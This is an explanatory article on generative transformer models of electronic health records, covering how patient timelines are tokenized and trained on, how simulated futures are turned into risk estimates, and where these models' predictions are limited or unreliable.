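# Generative transformer models of electronic health records: what simulated patient futures can and cannot reliably predict

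## What a generative health-record model is and what it is used for

A generative health-record model is a neural network that takes a patient's coded medical history and computes the probability of each possible next entry. To simulate a future, a computer draws one entry at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats the process. Running the simulation many times for the same patient gives many simulated futures. The share that contain a given event, such as a heart attack, is an estimate of the patient's risk of that event.

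Researchers have used these models to estimate the risk of disease, death and hospital readmission, to forecast how often patients will need care, and to produce artificial records that can be studied in place of real ones. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, opened its own model in February 2026 to researchers at the health systems that share data with it, before any use in routine care.

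### What a record contains

An electronic health record is the file that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. The structured part records age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs, vital signs and laboratory results, each in its own field. The rest is free text, such as doctors' notes, letters and imaging reports. *Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2024) puts the free text at about 80% of patient data. The structured part is tidier, though *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* describes records in general as irregularly sampled, noisy and full of missing values.

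Most structured entries are codes from a published list. In the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), E11 means type 2 diabetes, and the American version adds E11.65 for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar. The ATC system classifies drugs. Its codes that begin with A10 are for diabetes drugs, and A10BA02 is metformin. A laboratory entry pairs a code for the test with the measured value.

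A code records what a member of staff entered, which can differ from the patient's illness. Money can influence the choice of code, because American hospitals use diagnosis codes to sort each stay into a diagnosis-related group, which determines what the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay. A chronic disease can also appear in the record a year before or after its real onset, as Kraljevic and colleagues point out. Other entries are plainly wrong. The hospital data that Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) used in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer* recorded some patients as leaving before they arrived.

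Early diagnoses can also be guesses. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) built a family of models called Comet on Epic's data and tested it on patients later diagnosed with one of nine rheumatic diseases. At some point the largest model gave most of these patients at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis, whichever diagnosis they later received. The researchers attribute this partly to osteoarthritis being common among people with joint pain, and partly to doctors' first diagnoses and notes often being imprecise.

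A model trained on the codes in health records predicts which codes will be recorded next, so a 12% risk of heart failure means a 12% chance that somebody will record heart failure. That chance depends on the patient's heart, on whether the patient sees a doctor, and on whether the visit takes place in a hospital whose records the model's developers can see.

### Predicting the next entry

Developers first arrange each patient's events in order of time to form a patient timeline, then convert it into tokens. A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary and may stand for an event, part of an event, a range of values or a gap in time. The idea comes from language models, which treat text as a sequence of word fragments and produce each new fragment from all those before it. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative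 transformers*, noting that a disease history is also a sequence in which later items depend on earlier ones.

Training needs nobody to label the data, because the record already contains the right answers. The training program gives the model the first part of a real timeline, and the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the real next token was an order for metformin and the model had given it 5%. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that metformin would have scored a little higher in that position. At 20% the loss would be 1.6. Over all patients *i* and all positions *j* in their timelines, training seeks to make this sum as large as possible:

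L = Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(token *j* of patient *i* | all earlier tokens of patient *i*)

Even a trained model is usually unsure of the next step. On timelines from King's College Hospital in London that it had not trained on, the Foresight model of Kraljevic and colleagues had a loss of 3.14. In natural logarithms that is a typical probability of about 4% for the item that really came next. (Part of this is harmless, since the order in which staff enter two findings from one visit may mean nothing.)

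The network is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list with information from other tokens, weighted by their content, so the list for a foot ulcer code can include information from a diabetes code recorded nine years earlier. In a decoder-only transformer, each token can receive information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Kraljevic and colleagues chose the design for that reason. The main alternative, BERT, learns by filling in hidden tokens using those on both sides, which on a patient timeline would give the model information from the patient's future.

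### One patient and a hundred futures

Suppose a 71-year-old woman leaves the hospital after five days of treatment for heart failure. Her timeline contains a diabetes code from nine years ago, regular orders for metformin, kidney test results that slowly move into worse ranges, one earlier admission, and the present stay, which ends with a discharge token. Discharge is the prediction time, and the model receives none of her real record after that point. Her doctors want to know whether she will be readmitted within 30 days, which is the horizon.

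The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the computer draws one, in this case a gap of about a week. The model runs again on the timeline with that token added, and the next draws produce a clinic visit, a potassium test, an order for a stronger diuretic, and then a gap that passes day 30, so this future contains no readmission. The computer then starts again from the discharge. This time the draws produce an emergency visit on day nine, followed by an admission.

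Renc and colleagues, whose model is called ETHOS, end each run at a new admission, a death, or the moment when the time gaps add up to more than 30 days, whichever comes first. Suppose that of 100 runs for this patient, 12 end in an admission, 3 end in death, and 85 reach day 30. The estimated risk of readmission is then 12/100, or 12%. Such a share is called a Monte Carlo estimate. The user chooses the number of runs. Renc and colleagues made 20 per patient, while Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, made 50. Chance affects the result more when there are fewer runs.

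Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) objects to calling this prediction. On this view, the model is a simulator, and 12% is the share of simulated patients who return to hospital. Finding out whether 12% of real patients like this one return requires data on real outcomes.

### What simulation offers over a model for one outcome

The usual way to estimate readmission risk is with a task-specific model. An analyst collects records of several thousand past discharges, labels each one as readmitted within 30 days or not, and fits a statistical model to them. Common choices are logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of patient characteristics into a probability, and combinations of many small decision trees. The fitted model estimates the risk directly, without simulation, but it predicts only readmission. To predict kidney failure within a year, the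 analyst has to define a new group of patients, label their records and train another model.

A generative record model works zero-shot, meaning it needs no labelled examples of the task. If the invented patient's hundred simulated futures each run for a year, they can answer the second question as well as the first, by being searched for a different code. They also show timing and order, which a single probability leaves out. Each of the 12 readmissions falls on a particular day, and a code for kidney injury appears before it, after it or not at all. Waxler and colleagues tested the Comet models on 78 tasks, including predicting the number of emergency visits in the coming year, the length of a hospital stay, and which of nine liver, bile-duct and pancreas diagnoses a patient was about to receive. They add that clinicians can read individual futures to see how the model arrives at an outcome.

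This flexibility is limited to events in the model's vocabulary. If no code records whether the patient will be able to climb the stairs at home, no simulated future can include it, even though it matters a great deal to her. Simulation also takes more computing than a regression. Renc and colleagues expected responses to take between 1 and 30 seconds, depending on the task.

Some uses don't involve predicting a real patient's risk. Pang and colleagues used their model to generate about 3.7 million artificial patient records, which other researchers could use to develop methods with less risk to patients' privacy. Kraljevic and colleagues suggest using simulated cases to teach medical students. They advise against using their model, Foresight, in its current form to support clinical decisions, because it learned from past practice, which current guidelines may no longer recommend.

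### Ranking patients and stating risks

Four measures recur wherever researchers test such estimates.

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the outcome. If a hospital readmits 100 of 1,000 discharged patients, the prevalence is 10%.

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome received a higher stated risk than a random patient who does not. Suppose five patients have stated risks of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the hospital readmits the ones at 40% and 15%. Pairing each readmitted patient with each of the other three gives six pairs. The patient at 40% ranks above all three of the others, and the patient at 15% ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

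PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Flagging only the patient at 40% gives a precision of 1 and catches half of the readmissions. To catch the other half, the hospital must also flag the patient at 20%, who is not readmitted, so precision falls to 2/3. Averaging the precision at each true case, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.83 again here.

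AUROC and PR-AUC diverge when the outcome is rare. If we replace each patient who stayed out of hospital with ten who have the same stated risk, prevalence drops from 40% to about 6%. The AUROC remains 0.83, because each readmitted patient still ranks above the same share of those who weren't readmitted. But flagging the second readmitted patient now means also flagging ten patients who weren't readmitted, so precision at that point is 2/12 and the PR-AUC falls to 0.58.

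A PR-AUC means little without the prevalence of the outcome, which is roughly what guessing would score. In the zero-shot tests of Pang and colleagues, readmission of heart failure patients had a PR-AUC of 0.35, only about 1.4 times the score for guessing, since 25.7% of those patients were readmitted. Bypass surgery within a year of a first diagnosis of coronary artery disease occurred in 4.3% of patients, and a simpler variant of their model reached 0.55 for it, about 13 times the score for guessing.

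Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 30%, about 60 of them should have the outcome. None of the ranking measures tests this, as an invented hospital with 1,000 discharges shows:

| Group | Patients | Stated risk | Readmitted | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 800 | 20% | 40 | 5% |
| Higher risk | 200 | 60% | 60 | 30% |

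The model correctly ranks the higher-risk group above the lower-risk group, and its AUROC is 0.72 (with ties counted as half). Correct risks of 5% and 30% would give the same AUROC, because the order of the patients would not change. But the model's predicted risks imply 280 readmissions, and there were only 100. If the hospital telephones every patient whose predicted risk is above 15%, it will call all 1,000 patients instead of the 200 it would call using the correct risks.

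### The main models

Five models account for much of the published evidence. The two from 2024 established the method but are now dated, because later models use far more data or represent time more finely. In the table, "width" is how many numbers represent each token.

| Model | Year | Patients | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight (history) | 2024 | 811,336, from two London hospital trusts and the critical care units of a Boston hospital | 16 layers, width 512 | Kraljevic and colleagues |
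| ETHOS (history) | 2024 | 267,773, from the same Boston hospital | 6 layers, width 768 | Renc and colleagues |
| Comet | 2025 | 118 million, from Epic's Cosmos database | 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters | Waxler and colleagues |
| Delphi-2M | 2025 | 402,799 for training, from UK Biobank; 1.93 million Danes for outside testing | 2.2 million parameters | Shmatko and colleagues |
| CEHR-XGPT | 2025 | About 2.6 million for training, from Columbia University's medical centre in New York | 16 layers, width 768 | Pang and colleagues |

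Epic now calls the Comet models Curiosity. Cosmos holds more than 300 million patient records, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity—and the Future of Healthcare AI* (2026). The 118 million in the table are the filtered subset that Waxler and colleagues used.

Delphi-2M differs from the other models. It uses data from UK Biobank, a research cohort, and its timelines contain only the first occurrence of each broad ICD-10 diagnosis, together with death, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They don't include hospital admissions, so Delphi-2M cannot predict readmission. It also computes a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death, and a user can calculate a risk from those rates without simulating a patient's future.

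*Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes the ETHOS group's successor model. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) presents a simulator that produces laboratory values with decimals and units, and times to the minute, where most earlier models produce ranges. *PedsFM* (2026) applies the approach to children treated in intensive care at three American hospitals.

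All of these models differ from a chatbot that reads a patient's record. A chatbot is trained on general text and writes a risk estimate as part of its answer. A generative record model is trained on patient timelines and generates continuations of them, and the risk is calculated by counting how many of those continuations include the event. Epic offers both kinds. Its Curiosity model simulates patient futures, while its assistant Ask Emmie answers patients' questions from their health history. Foresight also draws on doctors' notes, but its forecasting model receives only coded concepts, which a separate program extracts from the notes. That program finds about 81% of the concepts.

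Direct comparisons of the two kinds of model are few and soon become outdated. Renc and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, the timelines of 2,000 patients with an explanation of the tokens, and asked it for the probability of readmission. ETHOS did significantly better. Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, tested nine language models on tables drawn from 50,000 emergency visits, but they asked for numerical answers about what the tables already contained and did not test forecasting.

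## Turning a patient record into tokens and training on it

A transformer receives only tokens, so any information left out when a record is converted to tokens is missing from every later prediction. To add it, developers have to retrain the model.

### A short record written as tokens

Take the invented heart failure patient nine years earlier, on the day a doctor diagnoses her diabetes. The doctor records E11.65, enters an HbA1c result of 8.4% and orders metformin, all within five minutes. (HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months.) She returns after 100 days, and a second test gives 7.1%. In the style that Renc and colleagues designed for ETHOS, this record comes out as ten tokens:

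| Token | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| `ICD_Type 2 diabetes mellitus` | First three characters of the diagnosis code, E11 |
| `ICD_4-5_65` | Fourth and fifth characters: with high blood sugar |
| `LAB_HbA1c_%` | An HbA1c test, measured in percent |
| `Q9` | A result in the ninth of ten value ranges |
| `ATC_drugs used in diabetes` | First three characters of the drug code, A10 |
| `ATC_4_B` | Fourth character |
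| `ATC_SUFFIX_A02` | The rest of the code, which identifies metformin |
| `3m-6m` | A gap of three to six months |
| `LAB_HbA1c_%` | A second HbA1c test |
| `Q7` | A result in the seventh value range |

Q9 and Q7 are value quantiles. For each test, the developers sort the results in the training data and divide them into ten ranges with equal numbers of results. For HbA1c, the ninth range might run from 8.0% to 9.4% and the seventh from 6.8% to 7.2%.

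ETHOS has 13 tokens for gaps in time. Gaps under five minutes get no token, and gaps over a year get repeated six-month tokens, so a gap of 1.4 years becomes three tokens. The program then deletes the exact times. Six more tokens at the start of the timeline give sex, race, marital status, body mass index, age and the year the record starts. Age and starting year are grouped into five-year bands.

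### Which events to keep

Comet's timelines leave out notes, images, allergies, vital signs such as blood pressure, and the log of drugs that nurses actually gave. Drug orders include the drug but not the dose. If a cardiologist doubles a patient's diuretic dose, the new order produces the same tokens as the old one, so the timeline omits a sign of worsening heart failure.

Some models also leave out less common tests and procedures. ETHOS keeps the 200 most common laboratory tests, which cover 95% of all tests in its data. Comet keeps 1,000 tests and the 1,500 most common procedures, which cover 97.3% of procedure entries. Comet can't simulate an operation outside that list, however likely it is for a particular patient.

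Delphi-2M's timelines are much sparser. They include only the first occurrence of each disease, so a second heart attack is not recorded. They also contain no laboratory values, which limits the model's predictions. Shmatko and colleagues found that a single HbA1c measurement predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from a person's whole disease history.

Developers choose which patients to include as well as which events. For Comet, Waxler and colleagues kept adults who had at least two face-to-face visits within two years, to exclude people who get their main care elsewhere. This rule also excludes adults who rarely see any doctor, so Comet's estimates for them are based on little evidence.

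### Splitting codes into tokens

The American version of ICD-10 has more than 70,000 codes. Comet splits each code into up to three parts, which lets it cover diagnoses with 2,429 tokens. Splitting also helps the model with rare codes, because it can use what it has learned about more common codes with the same beginning.

The drawback is that the later parts have no fixed meaning. The token for 21 means diabetic kidney disease after E11 but acute systolic heart failure after I50, so the model has to learn each pairing from data. Simulating one diagnosis can also take three draws, which sometimes produce a code that doesn't exist, although Waxler and colleagues found this rare in Comet and rarer still in the larger models.

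Delphi-2M uses only the first three characters of each ICD-10 code. E11 therefore covers type 2 diabetes both with and without kidney disease, so the model can predict the progression from one to the other only if the record includes a separate code for kidney disease.

### Binning laboratory values

In the example, results of 8.1% and 9.3% would both become Q9. This loss of detail is usually greatest at the ends of the scale, because ranges with equal numbers of results are wider where results are rare. Rare results are often the urgent ones. A potassium level of 5.5 is mildly high and a level of 7.5 can stop the heart, yet both may fall in the top tenth of results. The lost detail most affects predictions of sudden deterioration.

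A range can also hide which side of a threshold a value is on. Q7 in the example straddles 7%, a common treatment target, so a simulated future that contains Q7 doesn't show whether the patient reached the target. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on this kind of prediction, whether HbA1c would be below 7% two to four months after a change of diabetes drugs. If a model outputs only ranges, the answer depends partly on the rule for converting a range back into a number.

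Q8 and Q9 begin as unrelated symbols to the network, which has to learn that they are adjacent. ETHOS learned this. When Renc and colleagues plotted its internal representation of the ten tokens, the tokens lay in order from Q1 to Q10, with a wider gap between Q9 and Q10 than between the middle ranges.

More ranges would preserve more detail but leave fewer examples of each. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) tested a model called ORA with five or ten value ranges and eight or sixteen time ranges. On the Boston hospital data that ETHOS also uses, five value ranges with eight time ranges had the best average rank across their tasks. They did not test patient simulation, but they warn that such coarse ranges may be too imprecise for it.

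### Time as a series of gaps

Gaps of 95 and 170 days between events both become the token for three to six months, which is too coarse when a prediction horizon ends inside that range. If only one such token separates a discharge from a new admission in a simulated future, we cannot tell whether the admission came within four months.

Long gaps between records are even harder to handle. *SurvivEHR* (Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the records of 23 million patients of British general practices, where gaps of several years are common. An ETHOS-style timeline represents a ten-year gap as 20 tokens of six months each. Simulating that gap means drawing the same token 20 times in a row, and a small error in its probability compounds with each draw. If the model gives the token a probability of 95% each time, the whole gap has a probability of 36%; at 97%, it has a probability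 of 54%.

The order of events within a day can also mislead. The database behind Comet records only the day of a diagnosis, so the developers place diagnoses at the start of the visit, before the tests that may have led to them. As a result, the model gets little practice at inferring a diagnosis from tests done at the same visit. Comet's laboratory results appear at the time staff took the sample, so anyone testing a prediction made after sampling but before the result was available has to remove the result first. Otherwise, the model will receive information that no doctor had yet.

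### Age and competing rates in Delphi-2M

Shmatko and colleagues based Delphi-2M on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 marks each token by its position in the sequence. Delphi-2M replaces that position with the person's age in days, encoded using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. This lets the network distinguish two neighbouring diagnoses ten years apart from two a week apart, without gap tokens between them.

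Delphi-2M also predicts when the next event will happen. For each possible event *i*, the network's raw output *zᵢ* gives a daily rate:

λᵢ = exp(*zᵢ*), with the total rate Λ = Σᵢ λᵢ

The model treats the events as competitors. Each has its own random waiting time, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, and the shortest wait determines what happens next. Two results follow:

P(next event is *j*) = λⱼ / Λ

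p(time to next event = *t*) = Λ exp(−Λ*t*)

Multiplying them gives the joint density of the next event and its time, λⱼ exp(−Λ*t*). The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

loss = −ln λⱼ + Λ*t*

The first term falls when the model assigns a high rate to the event that happened. The second term rises with every rate, in proportion to how long the person went without an event, so the model can't lower its loss by assigning a high rate to every event.

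Suppose a man's yearly rates are 0.06 for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes, 0.01 for death and 0.20 for a "no event" token, explained below. The total is 0.30, so the expected wait for the next token is 1/0.30, or 3.3 years, and the chance that it is diabetes is 0.03/0.30, or 10%. If diabetes does come next, after two years, the loss is −ln(0.03) + 0.30 × 2, or about 4.1. His one-year risk of diabetes, calculated directly from its rate and ignoring competing events, is 1 − exp(−0.03), or 3.0%.

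These formulas assume that rates stay constant until the next event, but over decades rates change. A healthy woman may have no entry between the ages of 30 and 55, while her risk of most diseases climbs. Shmatko and colleagues therefore insert "no event" tokens at random ages, one every five years on average, and the network computes new rates at each of them. A user can also insert one at any age to get the rates at that age. Adding such tokens to an ordinary GPT model gave it nearly the same ability to rank people by risk as their model. The waiting-time output adds absolute rates and, with them, consistent estimates of when events will happen.

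Delphi-2M also blocks information from passing between tokens with the same date, and predicts each of them from the last entry before that date. The order of two diagnosis codes from the same day is arbitrary, and a model could otherwise score well by predicting the second from the first, which would be useless for forecasting.

UK Biobank recorded smoking, drinking and body mass when people joined, and everyone who joined was alive, so the data contain no deaths before that date. A model could therefore attribute the sudden appearance of deaths to these entries. Shmatko and colleagues moved the entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. This breaks the link but, as they acknowledge, probably also weakens the true effect of smoking in the model's forecasts.

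### How much history fits

A transformer can process only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit, its context length, is 2,048 tokens for ETHOS and 8,192 for Comet. In an example from Renc and colleagues, a short hospital stay takes about 80 tokens, half of them for 21 laboratory tests, so ETHOS can process roughly 25 such stays at once.

Comet's timelines average about 1,300 tokens, but many are longer than its 8,192-token context. These belong to the patients who have had the most care, who are often the sickest. If the heart failure patient had years of frequent blood tests, her diabetes code from nine years ago could fall outside the context, and the model would then estimate her risk of kidney failure without it. A simulated future takes up space in the same context, so a long simulation pushes out more of the real history.

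### Testing the choices against each other

Developers adopted most of these designs without comparing them under equal conditions. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, did so with the records of 2 million patients at a Toronto children's hospital. They trained eight models on the same transformer design, one for each combination of three choices:

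- a test and its result as one merged token, or as two;
- time as gap tokens, or as the patient's age in days attached to each token;
- a laboratory test as a single event, or as separate events for the order, the sample and the result.

For each of 74 prediction tasks, they then fitted a logistic regression to the model's internal summary of the patient.

Merging each test and its result into one token raised the AUROC in 73 of the 74 tasks, by 0.008 on average. In the diabetes example, the HbA1c token and Q9 would become one token meaning "HbA1c in the ninth range". Merging also cut the length of the timelines by about half and the computing needed for training by 39.5%, although it made the vocabulary two to three times as large.

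In a follow-up experiment, the merged and split versions scored about the same when the researchers removed all values and kept only the codes. Restoring the values improved the merged version's score by 0.009 but didn't change the split version's. The merged version kept its advantage when both versions were given the same number of past events, so the advantage didn't come from fitting in more history. The likely cause is that the split version uses the same value tokens for different tests and had too little data to learn thousands of test-value pairings. For example, Q9 means high blood sugar after a glucose test but poor kidney function after a creatinine test. Comet also splits tests from results, but it trained on nearly 700 times as many events, so splitting may hurt it less.

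Attaching age scored 0.007 higher than using gap tokens. In a separate comparison, gap tokens did slightly worse than giving the model only the order of events. A simulator still needs timing information, because a model that outputs neither gap tokens nor waiting times produces futures without dates, which cannot be used to count readmissions within 30 days. Guo and colleagues did not test this, since they did not simulate any futures. Elapsed time also had little to contribute to their tasks, because half of the Toronto timelines covered a day or less and most of the tasks concerned the current hospital stay.

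The researchers also applied the Toronto models to adult patients in Boston, where almost 70% of the entries had no matching token. Merging helped as much as it had in Toronto. Attaching ages helped less, and chance could explain the remaining advantage. Using separate events for order, sample and result, which had added 0.007 in Toronto, made no difference.

### Comet's training and its scaling law

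The records of Comet's 118 million patients hold 115 billion events, which become 151 billion tokens. Waxler and colleagues set aside a random 10% of patients for testing and trained Comet on the rest. Comet has the design of Qwen2, a family of language models, but its training started from random parameters, so nothing Qwen2 learned from text carried over.

Before training the final models, they had to decide how large to make them. With a fixed amount of computing, a larger model can process fewer tokens. A model that is too small can't represent the patterns in the data, and one that is too large has too little training to learn them. The researchers trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, at four fixed amounts of computing. At each amount, the loss plotted against the logarithm of model size formed a U-shaped curve, and the bottom of the curve gave the best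 size. Across the four amounts, the best number of parameters *N* and the best number of training tokens *D* grew with computing *C* as power laws:

*N* = *A* × *C*^0.520 and *D* = *B* × *C*^0.512

*A* and *B* are constants fitted to the data. Because the exponents are nearly equal, model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing, a model should have about 3.3 times as many parameters and train on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Language models have similar exponents, but the usual ratio for text is about 20 tokens per parameter, while Waxler and colleagues found a best ratio of about 1,000.

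| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Approximate passes over the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62 million | 90 billion | 0.7 |
| Medium | 119 million | 160 billion | 1.2 |
| Large | 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 12 |

The last column shows the number of passes over the training set, calculated by dividing the tokens processed by the roughly 136 billion tokens in the set. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a single pass suits a model of about 136 million parameters. The largest Comet model made about twelve passes over the same patients, and a model generally learns less from repeated data than from new data. One of the largest collections of health records in the world is therefore already small for a model that would be tiny by chatbot standards. Shmatko and colleagues reached the same limit at a much smaller model size, finding that around 2 million parameters worked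 best for data on 400,000 people that included only first diagnoses.

A lower loss is useful only if it improves predictions that somebody needs. Waxler and colleagues compared the loss with scores on three groups of tasks: predicting the contents of a single visit, outcomes in type 2 diabetes, and readmission within 30 days. They used the finished models and also partly trained versions of the small and medium ones. The scores followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which in general form is

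score = *low* + (*high* − *low*) / (1 + exp(*k*(*L* − *L₀*)))

Here *L* is the loss, *L₀* is the loss at which the score rises fastest, and *k* sets the steepness. The researchers left the largest model out of the fit so they could check the curve against its scores. Most curves had not flattened, which suggests that further training or larger models would still help.

*L₀* and *k* differed between tasks, so the same drop in loss can improve one prediction a lot and another hardly at all. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which record routine care. A model could therefore lower its loss by getting better at predicting routine blood tests, without getting better at predicting a rare cancer.

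### Training on times and values together

ETHOS and Comet learn about times and values only through tokens, using the ordinary next-token loss. That loss ignores how far a wrong value is from the true one. When the true result is Q9, it penalizes probability placed on Q8 as much as probability placed on Q1. It also doesn't account for censoring, which occurs when a record ends before an event that may still happen. If a patient's record continues for four years after a diabetes diagnosis without a stroke, that is evidence of a low stroke rate, even though a stroke may follow after the record ends. Next-token training never scores that evidence directly. Two models from 2026 change the loss to address these problems.

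SurvivEHR, the British general practice model of Gadd and colleagues, predicts which of 263 diagnoses, drug classes and tests comes next, and when. For each of them it outputs a curve showing the probability that this event comes next and does so by time *t*. Unlike Delphi-2M's exponential waiting times, the curves have no prescribed shape, so the chance of a repeat test can peak at three months. When the next event is a test, the model also predicts its value as a normal distribution. As Jing and colleagues write the loss, for a next event *m* after a wait Δ*t* with value *v*, it is

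loss = −ln p(Δ*t* | *m*, history) − ln p(*v* | *m*, history)

The two terms are separate, so for a given test the model treats the wait and the result as independent. In practice they are linked, because doctors repeat a test within hours when they expect a dangerous result but wait months when they expect a normal one.

ORA, the model of Jing and colleagues, drops that assumption. At each point in a timeline, and for every code *m* in the vocabulary, it fills in a grid of probabilities *Pᵐ*[*k*, *l*], where *k* is a range of waiting times and *l* a range of values. The loss then depends on whether the code appears later in the record:

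- If *m* next occurs in time range *k* with a value in range *l*, the loss is −ln *Pᵐ*[*k*, *l*].
- If the record ends in time range *k* and *m* has not occurred, the loss is −ln(1 − *S*), where *S* is the sum of the grid over all values and all times up to *k*.

Suppose that on the day of the diabetes diagnosis, ORA assigns a probability of 8% to the cell in which the next HbA1c result falls. The loss for the HbA1c code is −ln(0.08), or 2.5. If the model also gives kidney failure a 2% chance of appearing before the record ends, and it never appears, the loss for that code is −ln(0.98), or 0.02. Each position in a timeline therefore trains the model on every code, including those that never occur.

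To measure the effect of the loss alone, Jing and colleagues kept the tokens and the transformer the same and changed only what the model had to predict. Over six yes-or-no tasks on the Boston data, the average AUROC was 0.776 when the model predicted only the next code, 0.795 when it predicted the time to each code, and 0.800 with the full time-and-value grid. Most of the gain came from predicting time. Values mattered more for predicting laboratory results, where the grid raised the share of variation in platelet counts that the model explained from 31% to 61%, but repeating the patient's last platelet count explained 91%. The comparison is weak evidence about Comet or ETHOS, because those models predict gap and value tokens and the next-code version did not have to.

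The evidence for SurvivEHR's loss also has a weakness. Gadd and colleagues ranked all 263 events by predicted risk and checked where the true next event fell. On average it was in the top 2 for SurvivEHR, the top 36 for a list that ordered events by how common they are, and the top 80 for the same transformer trained as an ordinary classifier. A classifier that ranks events less accurately than a fixed list has probably been trained badly or is poorly suited to this measure, so the size of SurvivEHR's lead over it is weak evidence for the loss.

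SurvivEHR predicted the next event well, but not events much further ahead. When Gadd and colleagues had it simulate several events in a row, it no longer beat the list of common events after four steps. They also had it rank people with type 2 diabetes by their five-year risk of high blood pressure. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.561 without further training and 0.824 after training on labelled examples.

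Jing and colleagues did not simulate patients with ORA. ORA's grids treat the codes as independent given the patient's history, so drawing a date for every code at once could place a heart attack after the patient's death. A simulator built on ORA would have to keep only the earliest event, add it to the timeline and recompute all the grids.

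## Turning simulated futures into a probability

Under a generative record model, a patient's risk of an outcome is the total probability of all possible futures that contain it. There are too many futures to add up directly. Comet's vocabulary of 7,105 tokens, for example, allows more than 10³⁸ different futures of only ten tokens. Developers therefore estimate the risk from a random sample of futures.

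### From prediction time to M/N

The readmission estimate for the invented heart failure patient takes six steps:

1. Fix the prediction time (her discharge).
2. Choose the tokens that count as the outcome (a hospital admission).
3. Set the horizon (30 days).
4. Choose a stopping rule (admission, death or day 30 on the simulated clock), with a limit on the number of tokens for futures that reach none of these.
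5. Sample *N* futures independently, each from the same real history.
6. Count the futures in which the outcome occurs within the horizon, *M*, and report *M*/*N*.

The second step introduces error if the outcome is defined differently for real and simulated patients. In Comet's tests of new chronic disease, a real patient counted as a case after a diagnosis at two outpatient visits, or at one emergency, urgent care or inpatient visit. A simulated patient needed only one diagnosis code from a visit of the right type. This looser rule raises the predicted risk above the observed frequency, even if the model is perfect.

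The clock in the fourth step is approximate because a gap token covers a range of times. Waxler and colleagues advance the clock by the geometric midpoint of the range, so a gap of three to six months counts as √(3 × 6), or about 4.2 months. An event that follows one such gap therefore always falls inside a five-month horizon and outside a four-month one.

Laboratory thresholds cause a similar problem when they fall inside a value range. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a model of intensive care patients at a Massachusetts health system and calculated such risks twice, without and with the range that contains the threshold. If 30 of 100 futures have a result in a range entirely below the threshold and another 10 have one in the range that straddles it, the two estimates are 30% and 40%, and the reported risk is their midpoint, 35%. The paper also excluded futures in which nobody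 measured the substance, since a real patient without the test has no result to compare with.

The estimated probability also depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and developers of health-record models generally use it. Chatbots often use a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so two options with probabilities of 10% and 90% end up at about 1% and 99%. Rare outcomes would almost disappear from the simulated futures.

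When several outcomes are estimated from the same set of futures, the errors in those estimates are linked. Lyu and colleagues used the same 50 futures per patient for 19 outcomes. If, by chance, too many of a patient's futures include an early collapse in blood pressure, the estimates for ventilation and death will probably be too high as well.

### Futures that stop too early

A future may hit the token limit before it reaches either the outcome or the horizon. Suppose that of 100 futures for the heart failure patient, 12 end in readmission, 3 in death and 60 at day 30, while 25 run out of tokens first. The answer depends on what the analyst does with those 25:

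| Treatment of the 25 unfinished futures | Calculation | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no readmission | 12/100 | 12% |
| Leave them out | 12/75 | 16% |
| Count them as readmissions | 37/100 | 37% |

The first and last rows give the lowest and highest estimates these futures allow. The 3 deaths belong in the denominator in every row, because a patient who dies before being readmitted can no longer be readmitted.

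The usual practice is to leave out unfinished futures. Waxler and colleagues do this with Comet, whose futures were limited to 2,000 tokens in most tests, and *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the same rule for 20 futures per patient. Pang and colleagues discard any future in which the model produces an end-of-record token too early, and sample another in its place. This keeps the number of futures at 50 but has the same expected result as leaving out the discarded futures without replacing them. Real records end for several reasons, including death, so if some of the discarded endings represent deaths, the estimate applies only to patients who survive.

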